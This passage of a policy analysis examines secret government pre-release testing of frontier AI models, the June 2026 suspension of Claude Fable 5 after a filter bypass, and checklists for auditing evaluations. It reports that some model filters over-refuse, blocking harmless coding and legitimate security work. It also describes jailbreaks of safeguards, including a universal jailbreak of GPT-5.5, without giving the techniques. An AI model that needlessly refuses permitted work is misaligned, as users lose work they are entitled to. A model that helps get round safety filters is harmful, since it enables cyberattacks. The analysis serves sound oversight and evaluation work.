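Governments can publish a threshold based on something easier to measure, such as the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and De Mooy notes that an American bill now before Congress uses 10²⁶. A developer knows this number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation to reach a given ability. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, an equally capable one would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, far below the American threshold.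 Further training after the main run can also add dangerous abilities with little extra computation.

De Mooy therefore suggests using a published figure only as a screen, to tell developers that they may face review, and basing the decision on tests of dangerous ability. That seems the best use of the comparison. The screen needs to be low enough to catch efficient models, even though many harmless models will then get a first check too.

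Export controls also rely on statutes and regulations backed by civil and criminal penalties, whereas the order invokes no statute, as Just Security explains. A voluntary process arguably needs less notice because nobody can be punished for misjudging it, but this holds only if companies really are free to stay out.

Semafor's columnist compares AI models to medicines and cars, which governments don't approve by secret methods. A carmaker that knows the details of a crash test can pass by building a stronger car, which is what the regulator wants, but a developer that knows the details of a hacking test can produce a low score without making the model any safer. This difference justifies hiding the tasks but not the rules of the process.

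### Deadlines and reasons

De Mooy points out that the order specifies "up to 30 days" but not when that period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out. The government could delay a release indefinitely, without ever refusing it, by repeatedly asking for more time.

De Mooy proposes a fixed time limit for reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Each review would end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. The government would have to give written reasons for each outcome.

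If the testers are short of staff or the model is unusually hard to test, release by default at the deadline could produce a false clearance. But without a deadline, a slow agency has no reason to speed up, and delays also harm the people who would have used the model to find and repair flaws. The default is reasonable as long as officials can lawfully stop a dangerous release, but it isn't clear that they can. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to create a temporary power to restrict models, with safeguards against misuse.

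Reasons for a designation are useful even when the government removes much of the detail. A developer who learns that "the model broke into hardened systems without help" knows which safeguards to build, and the statement doesn't reveal which systems the NSA used. If the government gave only the designation, the developer would have to guess which safeguards were needed.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

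The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes.

Combining the two roles is common in testing, as when a university department writes and marks its own exams and sets the pass mark. This becomes dangerous when nobody else can see the standard, because the examiner can then change it after seeing a result. With Claude Opus 4, outsiders could at least compare Anthropic's result with a published limit. If the NSA lowered its cut score to catch one company's model, or raised it to spare another's, nobody outside the government would know.

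The NSA also benefits from a designation, because it gets to examine covered models early. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency has a key role in the testing programme. An intelligence agency that wants to see every model has a reason to set the threshold low. A low threshold would make false alarms more likely than false clearances, which may suit the public if the only consequence is a short review. False alarms are a bigger problem if designation also delays a release or limits who can buy the model.

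The NSA is still worth involving because few organisations know as much about attacking well-defended computers. The Federation's proposal would keep it involved but, as a check, have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

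These centres would be well insulated from the developers but much less so from the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They may hesitate to tell a major customer that its test is flawed. The Federation also accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources. The proposal would be stronger if another department chose and paid the assessor. The NSA could also give the assessor the cut score before testing began, so that the assessor would notice any later change without the number being made public. If officials overruled the assessor, they could explain why in writing to the relevant committees of Congress.

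Other critics want stricter rules. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. That would settle who has to take part, but even with a mandatory audit, the NSA could still both write the test and grade it.

### What an appeal could review

The order gives developers no way to appeal a decision. De Mooy wants them to be able to appeal to another government authority, and the Center for American Progress wants them to have access to the courts. Either kind of appeal would be difficult because developers aren't allowed to see the test they would be arguing against.

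Many of the problems that can arise in an evaluation are unrelated to the content of its tasks. A reviewer with a security clearance could check that the NSA tested the right version of the model, fixed the cut score and the number of attempts beforehand, and applied the same rules to other companies. The reviewer could also look for faults in the test environment, read any evidence the developer had submitted, and confirm that the officials had the authority they claimed. The developer would only need to know whether the evaluation passed each check.

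The tasks themselves are harder to challenge. A developer might suspect that they measure knowledge of one obscure program, but it couldn't show this without reading them. An expert with a security clearance could make the argument in private on the developer's behalf. But the expert couldn't share the details with the developer, which would have to trust advice it couldn't check.

Another possibility is a retest with new tasks, which avoids any argument about the old ones. The rule for combining the results then matters a great deal. Take the earlier example of a 20-task test that clears any model solving fewer than half of the tasks. Suppose that a model with a true success rate of 60% is dangerous, that one with a rate of 40% is safe, and that every developer whose model fails the test appeals:

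| Rule | Dangerous model cleared | Safe model restricted |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 13% | 24% |
| New 20-task test replaces the first | 24% | 6% |
| Both sets of results count, 40 tasks in all | 16% | 9% |

Replacing the first result nearly doubles the risk of a false clearance, because a dangerous model gets a second chance to pass by luck. Counting both sets of results gives a safe model most of the same benefit and adds much less risk. These figures assume independent tasks of equal difficulty. The NSA would also need enough secret tasks for a second set.

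The restriction could stay in place during an appeal, since a released model may be impossible to recall. The appeal would then have to be quick, because a developer that replaces its models every few months gains little from winning after half a year.

### Who gets the model first

The choice of trusted partners may affect more people than the test does. A bank or hospital that gets a powerful model early can find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers have similar tools, while its competitors wait for access. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had access by August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

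Without criteria, officials can reward friends and punish opponents. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware, warned that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party's committee early access before an election and denying it to the other party's. No evidence has emerged that either has happened, but under the present rules an excluded organisation could not find out why it was excluded.

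Large companies could also shape the rules in their own favour. The order directs officials to design the framework with AI developers and names no other group. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about industry's influence on the framework.

Keeping the criteria for choosing partners secret would add little security, because attackers would learn almost nothing from a rule that operators of power grids and hospitals qualify if they can keep the model secure. The partners' names are more sensitive, because someone could steal access from any of them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which would leave the names private. The criteria should reserve places for small organisations. The order mentions rural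 hospitals, community banks and local utilities as users the government should help, and they are the least likely to have lobbyists.

### Whether the process is really voluntary

The order sets no penalty for a company that ignores the framework and releases its model. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

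Fear of something worse could be enough to make companies comply. Let D be the cost of submitting a model for review, R the cost of a forced withdrawal, and q the amount by which refusing raises the chance of one. A company that cares only about money will submit whenever

D < q × R

If a 30-day delay costs $300 million and a forced withdrawal would cost $4 billion, a company will submit its model, even without an order, once it thinks that refusing raises the risk of withdrawal by more than 7.5 percentage points. The June export controls on Anthropic showed every developer that this risk was real. The Center for American Progress calls the controls an implicit threat that effectively turned the process into licensing.

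Companies may have other reasons to take part. Just Security argues that leading developers benefit from a partnership with the White House because it lends them the government's authority and helps them keep out competitors. A company may also want the NSA's help in finding dangers it has missed. Not every delay reflects government pressure, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September under its own safety standards, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The clearest case of government approval, GPT-5.6, came before the framework existed.

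If a company refused review, or released a covered model against officials' wishes, and suffered no consequences, that would be decisive evidence that the process is voluntary. No such case is publicly known. The review therefore probably works as a condition of release for the largest American developers, and until such a case emerges, the government should give them the notice, reasons and appeal that a formal condition would require. If the process turns out to be as voluntary as described in the order, these protections will have been only a small burden on the government.

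Because the test is voluntary and secret, the public can't tell whether a newly released model scored below the threshold, scored above it and went through 30 days of review, or never took the test. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part. De Mooy suggests that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Developers could also state in each system card whether they submitted the model, in which version and for how many days.

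## The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models off for everyone. The controls made AI companies wary of refusing a voluntary review. Several teams had already tested the models, but it is still unclear whether the order was based on any test, and whether another company's model would have been treated the same way.

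### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had filters that redirected risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets defenders find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

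Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's cybersecurity filters and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. Jassy then stressed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the hacking abilities of every company's leading models were a concern. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

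Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests.

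### What testers knew before the release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, wrote a working attack in 88.4% of trials on known flaws in Firefox, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable's safety therefore depended almost entirely on its filters, and most of the evidence for releasing it came from attempts to break them.

An automated attacker got Fable to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 fitted with filters similar to Fable's. Contestants found two bypasses that worked on single tasks but no universal jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of forbidden abilities. A private contest on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Contestants couldn't automate their attacks or go back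 a step after the filter blocked them, so a determined attacker might have done better.

UK AISI had more success. Within a few hours, its staff found a bypass that got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole one. They were still working when Anthropic released the model.

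Anyone who read the system card on 9 June could have learned that experts had already bypassed the filters in the same area where Amazon later did, though Amazon may have found an easier or more useful bypass. Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and any bypass to be narrow or require substantial resources, but it had never claimed that they were perfect. UK AISI's quick success with single questions casts some doubt on that expectation, and Anthropic could have waited for the institute to finish testing.

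### Two accounts of the bypass

Trump adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account on social media. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* also reports the claim that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to fix or withdraw the model.

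Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. The company's 30 June account added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. That makes the finding somewhat more serious than Anthropic first suggested. But Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) points out that defenders also write such demonstrations to understand and fix flaws.

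| Point in dispute | Government's side | Anthropic's side | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bypass produced | Dangerous hacking ability | Routine defensive work | Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, sides with Anthropic |
| Warning given | Hours of talks early on 12 June | A call at 1 p.m. setting a 90-minute deadline, with no details of the threat | None public |
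| Response to the request | Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model | The bypass revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems | None public |
| Basis for the order | The government's own assessment of the risk | Verbal evidence of one narrow bypass | The government has not published its assessment |

Moussouris is the closest to an independent witness, although Anthropic supplied the report. Most of the other claims are supported only by one side's statements.

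According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited export regulations in the letter that gave the order and did not mention cybersecurity. Rozenshtein notes that using a model over the internet may not count as an export, so it is doubtful that those regulations apply. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said assessing models was CAISI's job and that this kind of letter needed no review by other departments.

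Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new filters and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers rated the original filters higher than the order implied. But CAISI's view is public only in Anthropic's paraphrase, and nobody has said whether CAISI formed it before or after 12 June.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the suspension. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable came out. By then, Anthropic had given Mythos to more organisations than officials had approved, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecoms company quickly when asked. A ban on foreigners makes more sense as a response to that worry than to the bypass, which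 an American criminal could use just as well. If foreign access was the real concern, Anthropic spent two weeks addressing a different problem.

### Whether GPT-5.5 was a comparable case

Anthropic's defenders argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things and the government took no action against it. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, states that the two models have similar capabilities. It cites a vendor's comparison of how well they write software, which is weak evidence about their hacking ability.

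Anthropic made a narrower comparison by giving other models the work described in Amazon's report. It found that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. If those results are right, this bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But they don't show that the models are equally capable, because models that all succeed at these tasks may still differ on harder ones.

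Mythos 5 did better than GPT-5.5 on harder tests. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of the 16 attack stages in ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 reached 4.44. UK AISI also found Mythos 5 ahead on its expert-level tasks. In the institute's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos 5 succeeded in six of ten attempts, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three of ten for GPT-5.5. This last result is weak evidence on its own, because two models with the same 45% success rate would differ by at least three successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. Still, the evidence as a whole supports the official who told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set.

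That argument is flawed because the public had Fable, not Mythos. The comparison should rest on how much an attacker could get out of each product with its safeguards on, and by that measure GPT-5.5 may have been more dangerous than Fable. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. UK AISI got less out of Fable, though it warned against comparing its Fable results with its tests of other models' safeguards.

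To settle this, testers would need to give equally skilled teams the same amount of time to attack Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tasks would have to include some that Mythos 5 can do without safeguards and GPT-5.5 can't. The government had a safety reason to treat Fable differently if the team attacking it completed those tasks, but not if both teams got equally far. Nobody has published such a test. CAISI may have run one privately, but officials have not said so.

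Without that evidence, people have looked at the administration's motives. It had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Officials who dislike a company can still be right about its model, so this history doesn't prove unequal treatment, but it is a good reason to demand proof that the administration treated Anthropic the same as other developers.

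### The gated release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request while Fable was still offline. This weakens the theory that officials wanted only to punish Anthropic.

OpenAI received a request before launch and no existing customer lost access, whereas Anthropic received an order after launch, backed by civil and criminal penalties. Timing explains part of the difference, since officials had already dealt with Fable by the time GPT-5.6 was ready. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of Fable's release date several times and heard no objection. If so, officials could have asked for the same kind of limited release in early June. The government also hasn't published test results for GPT-5.6, so outsiders can't judge whether it posed a similar risk or whether the restrictions were proportionate to that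 risk.

### Who bore the cost

Fable's users had no warning. National Law Review told businesses to look for internal tools and sales systems that called the model automatically, and cautioned that switching to another model might need a separate review. Opus 4.8 stayed available, so many customers mainly lost quality and time rather than all service. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein observes that a control on the model's weights could lock out some of the people needed to repair the model.

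Foreign security partners waited longest to regain access to Mythos 5. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them overseas, but the first to get Mythos 5 back were American. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating over the rest. Their practical loss may have been small if they kept the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover and which UK AISI found about as capable as Mythos 5. But foreign banks and telecoms companies now have to plan for the possibility that the US government will remove a defensive tool within hours, as it did here.

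The suspension gave Anthropic's competitors a chance to win its customers, and it gives companies a new reason to search for weaknesses in each other's models. That could be useful, because rivals are motivated to find them. But if a single report can take a product off the market, officials need to verify the report first and check whether the same technique works on the reporting company's own models. Amazon's part doesn't look like sabotage, because it told Anthropic about the bypass, it stood to lose money on its investment, and Jassy had raised concerns about the whole industry.

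Public trust is harder to measure. According to Anthropic's side, the government raised no objection before the release. It then forced the model offline and later allowed it back. Sexton complains that the government explained neither the reversal nor what had made the model safe. A hospital deciding whether to rely on Fable can't tell whether the model was dangerous and Anthropic fixed it, or whether it was acceptable all along. The hospital therefore doesn't know whether it should worry about similar weaknesses in other models or about another order that takes an acceptable model offline.

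All of this has to be weighed against what could have happened if the bypass had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos. Bessent particularly feared an attack on the global financial system, which could easily have done more harm than 18 days without Fable, and most of the victims would never have used the model. *The Once and Future Fable 4* discusses a claim, passed on by Senator Mark Warner, that Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during an exercise. The essay rightly cautions against making too much of this, since the claim is second-hand and the conditions of the exercise are unknown. But officials who had heard it would naturally have been alarmed by news of any bypass. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no bypass that had led to harm, but this is only partly reassuring because the model had been public for just three days.

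### Faults in the test and faults in the decision

Under Messick's theory, a bad outcome counts against a test's validity only if a defect in the measurement caused it. Suppose the pre-release testers had missed a bypass because none of their tasks involved ordinary-looking requests to review code, and attackers had then used it to do serious damage. That damage would count against the tests' validity, because they left out part of what they were supposed to measure. If the testers had found the bypass and Anthropic had released the model anyway, the damage would count against Anthropic's decision instead.

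The customers' losses came from a 90-minute deadline, an order that covered every foreign national, and Anthropic's inability to check nationality. More accurate scores would not have changed any of these, unless the assessors in the government's unpublished evaluation mistook routine defensive work for the ability to build a weapon. In that case, the whole suspension resulted from an invalid test.

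A sound evaluation can also lead to an unfair decision. CAISI could, for example, attack two companies' products and accurately find that each lets an attacker complete 30% of a set of dangerous tasks. If the government then withdraws one product and leaves the other on sale, both scores are still correct, but officials have used them unfairly against the company that lost its product. A rule, fixed beforehand, that attaches the same consequence to the same score would help that company, whereas improving the test would not.

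### Acting before the evidence is complete

The best defence of the government is that waiting risked an attack on a bank or a power grid, which would have been irreversible, whereas too much caution could be corrected later, as with Opus 4.

That defence gets weaker with time. Suppose a day offline costs Anthropic and its users $50 million, while a bypass that unlocked the model's full abilities would cause $1 billion of expected damage a day. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is that serious exceeds 5%. Officials who had Amazon's report and no time to check it might reasonably have put the chance higher. If tests over the weekend then lowered the estimate to 1%, each further day offline would cost five times the damage it could be expected to prevent.

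The real figures are unknown, but the most useful check, whether other models could do what the report described, was quick. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had already confirmed they could, and government testers could have repeated that work within days. Some of the remaining time went into building and testing the new filter. The filter was worth having, but whether Fable needed to stay offline for it depends on how serious the original bypass was.

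Urgency can justify acting without a full evaluation, but it doesn't explain why officials didn't tell Anthropic in a sentence or two what the threat was, or set a date for reconsidering the order. It also doesn't explain why they still haven't published even a summary of their reasons.

### Proposals for mandatory review

Sexton wants Congress to require a review of every frontier model before release, and wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. Discretion lets officials respond to dangers that no statute anticipated, but it also lets them treat two similar companies differently without having to explain why.

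The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It was still a proposal when Sexton wrote about it in August, and no vote is publicly known. The bill would have the government license private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft from the same two representatives, also relies on such auditors.

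Sexton's main objection is that neither text requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release. The FRONTIER Act therefore lacks the mandatory pre-release review that Sexton wants. Developers would also pay their own auditors, who might hesitate to report a client.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan points out that the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. Anthropic proposed a system closer to aviation safety regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Amodei wanted this power to come with protections against political favouritism, and published the idea days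 before Anthropic's models went offline.

The pre-release reviews might not have prevented the dispute over Fable, because Amazon found its bypass after the release. Officials also need a way to judge how serious a bypass is when it is found that late. Anthropic has been drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. The scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June, but the companies writing it also have products to protect. Measuring added ability against existing tools could also lower standards, since each weak safeguard on the market would make the next one look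 acceptable.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering an emergency after release. It would leave the decision with the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter, but an outside auditor would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. If Anthropic and Moussouris described Amazon's report correctly, the report's findings would not have met that standard. Congress could strengthen the bill by making an emergency order expire after a week or two unless the Commerce Department gave written reasons and showed that it had tested comparable products the same way.

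## Checklists for auditing evaluations

Auditors licensed under the FRONTIER Act would need to know what to look for in a developer's tests. Researchers have proposed several checklists since 2025. Some cover the test itself, and others cover what the developer reports about it. A separate framework rates how much confidence an audit deserves.

### What developers report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reports on benchmark tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat that a test addresses, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation. A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for the rest. For example, a report gets half a point for stating whether a score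 is strong evidence that the model has or lacks an ability. The full point also requires the score ranges, a reason for them, and a statement of whether the developer chose them before running the test.

STREAM's points measure how open a report is, so a report on a badly flawed test can earn full marks if it lets readers see the flaws. STREAM also leaves out human uplift trials, so it wouldn't cover the trial that mattered most for Claude Opus 4.

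In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist, which all three had helped write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the checklist. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and eight were fully met. The reporting on each individual test met fewer. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. None of the companies gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

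Such details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when asked to pick one right answer, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that made the test, asked them to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others.

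*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the people doing the testing. An audit card gives an evaluation's justifications, assumptions and limitations, and covers six features: who the auditors were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. The researchers scored 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account.

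The average score was 0.86. Among the six features, reports scored highest on what the auditors tested (1.25) and how they tested it (1.15), and lowest on access (0.35) and integrity, which covers selection and pay (0.15). All seven reports by outside evaluators scored zero on integrity, and the only three reports with any information on it came from developers.

Checklists take time to fill in, and developers often skip them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues therefore built software that collects published results and flags missing information, described in *EVALUATION CARDS* (2026). It covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and 96.5% of those results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. That figure may be too high because the software can overlook settings that developers published elsewhere.

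For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% limit in 51.9% of cases. A reader with only one report therefore can't assume that another tester would get a similar score.

### Whether the test is any good

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and offers ten recommendations and a checklist for people designing new ones. It calls for benchmarks that test for unfamiliar dangers as well as known ones, estimate how likely and severe a harm is, and connect scores to events outside the test.

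Of the 210 benchmarks, 81% tested only for risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 79% mainly reported pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Many of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses or behaves well, so these figures are weak evidence about capability evaluations. The advice on likelihood still applies. If two models each mishandle 2% of the dangerous requests in a test, but one is used in a product that receives such requests ten times as often, that product will produce about ten times as many failures.

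Caban's eight prescriptions concern tests of AI agents. Besides the minimum levels of agreement between graders, which rise with the stakes, Caban asks testers to:

- compare simulated users with real ones
- choose a measure of agreement that suits the number of graders and the scale
- report two such measures when the scale has several steps
- use AI judges from at least two developers
- have experts check tasks that an AI wrote
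- break results down by users' language and dialect
- publish the agreement figures

So many checks are needed because faults at different stages multiply. If a test loses 30% of its validity through poor tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulated users and 25% through poor grading, it retains 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban calls this a conceptual limit, not a theorem, and it assumes that the faults are independent. He could not complete the calculation for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined, because nobody had suitably measured the grading stage. The formula is more useful as a reminder to check every stage than as a way to score a test.

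### How far to trust an auditor

An "audit" can be anything from a week of questions to an investigation of a whole company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's claims and also examine its wider practices, including how it uses models internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

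Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Level 4 auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would affect their conclusions. This matters because companies have cheated on safety tests before. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. A level 1 auditor who relied on the company's own data could easily miss similar cheating.

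The levels measure the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company. In a level 2 audit, auditors could conclude with great confidence that a developer's tests are poor.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes some of these ideas. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations with sound methods, results that hold outside the test and enough documentation to repeat the work. Elicitation has to match what a realistic attacker could manage. Developers must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They send a full report to the EU's AI Office, but the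 public may see only a summary.

The Act's duties for these developers took effect in August 2025. As passed in 2024, the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a developer that ignores the Code can avoid them by complying with the Act in another way.

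Public benchmarks won't be enough for this purpose. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the abilities listed under the Act. It found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. So developers have to write their own tests for these abilities, and these are the hardest tests for outsiders to check.

### What the tools leave out

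None of these tools is organised around Kunnan's five criteria, and no published proposal seems to apply those criteria directly to AI capability evaluations. The closest proposal, *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024), combines the theory of test validation with principles for responsible AI, but it concerns AI used in tests of people. The mapping in the table is therefore new, and the makers of the tools might map them differently.

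| Tool | Validity | Absence of bias | Access | Administration | Social consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Main focus | Not covered | Elicitation | Model version, runs, time to interpret results | Overall risk only |
| Audit Cards | Reasons, assumptions, limits | Auditors' possible biases | Evaluators' access and resources | Procedure, selection and pay | A way to request corrections |
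| Safety benchmark review | Main focus | Biased labels, leaked questions | Little | Little | Severity and likelihood of harm |
| Caban's prescriptions | Main focus | Dialects, AI judges that favour their own family | Not covered | Grading and simulated users | Higher standards for higher stakes |
| AI Assurance Levels | Left to the auditor | Not covered | Auditors' access to confidential material | Main focus | Kinds of harm to examine |
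| EU Code | Sound methods, results that generalise | Not covered | Elicitation, outside evaluators | Documentation, qualified staff | Large-scale risks |

The tools cover absence of bias least. Where they mention bias, the term usually refers to unequal treatment of users or slanted grading. An auditor could complete every list without asking whether a task is harder for one company's model than for an equally able model from another. Caban's rule about AI judges comes closest to addressing this, since a judge that prefers models from its own developer would distort a comparison.

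The checklists cover whether evaluators can access the model, but contain little on whether a small developer can afford the test.

Discussion of social consequences mostly covers harm from misuse, with little on people who lose from a false alarm or on how the balance between attackers and defenders shifts after a release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* illustrates this shift. In November 2026 OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on open sale two weeks after limiting comparable hacking abilities to vetted security teams, and PYMNTS concluded that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. That conclusion overlooks the stricter refusals in the public version. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that these refusals also block some legitimate research and make the new models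 less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Even a perfect STREAM score would not help a bank assess either effect.

### An audit of GPT-6.2 Astra's biology result

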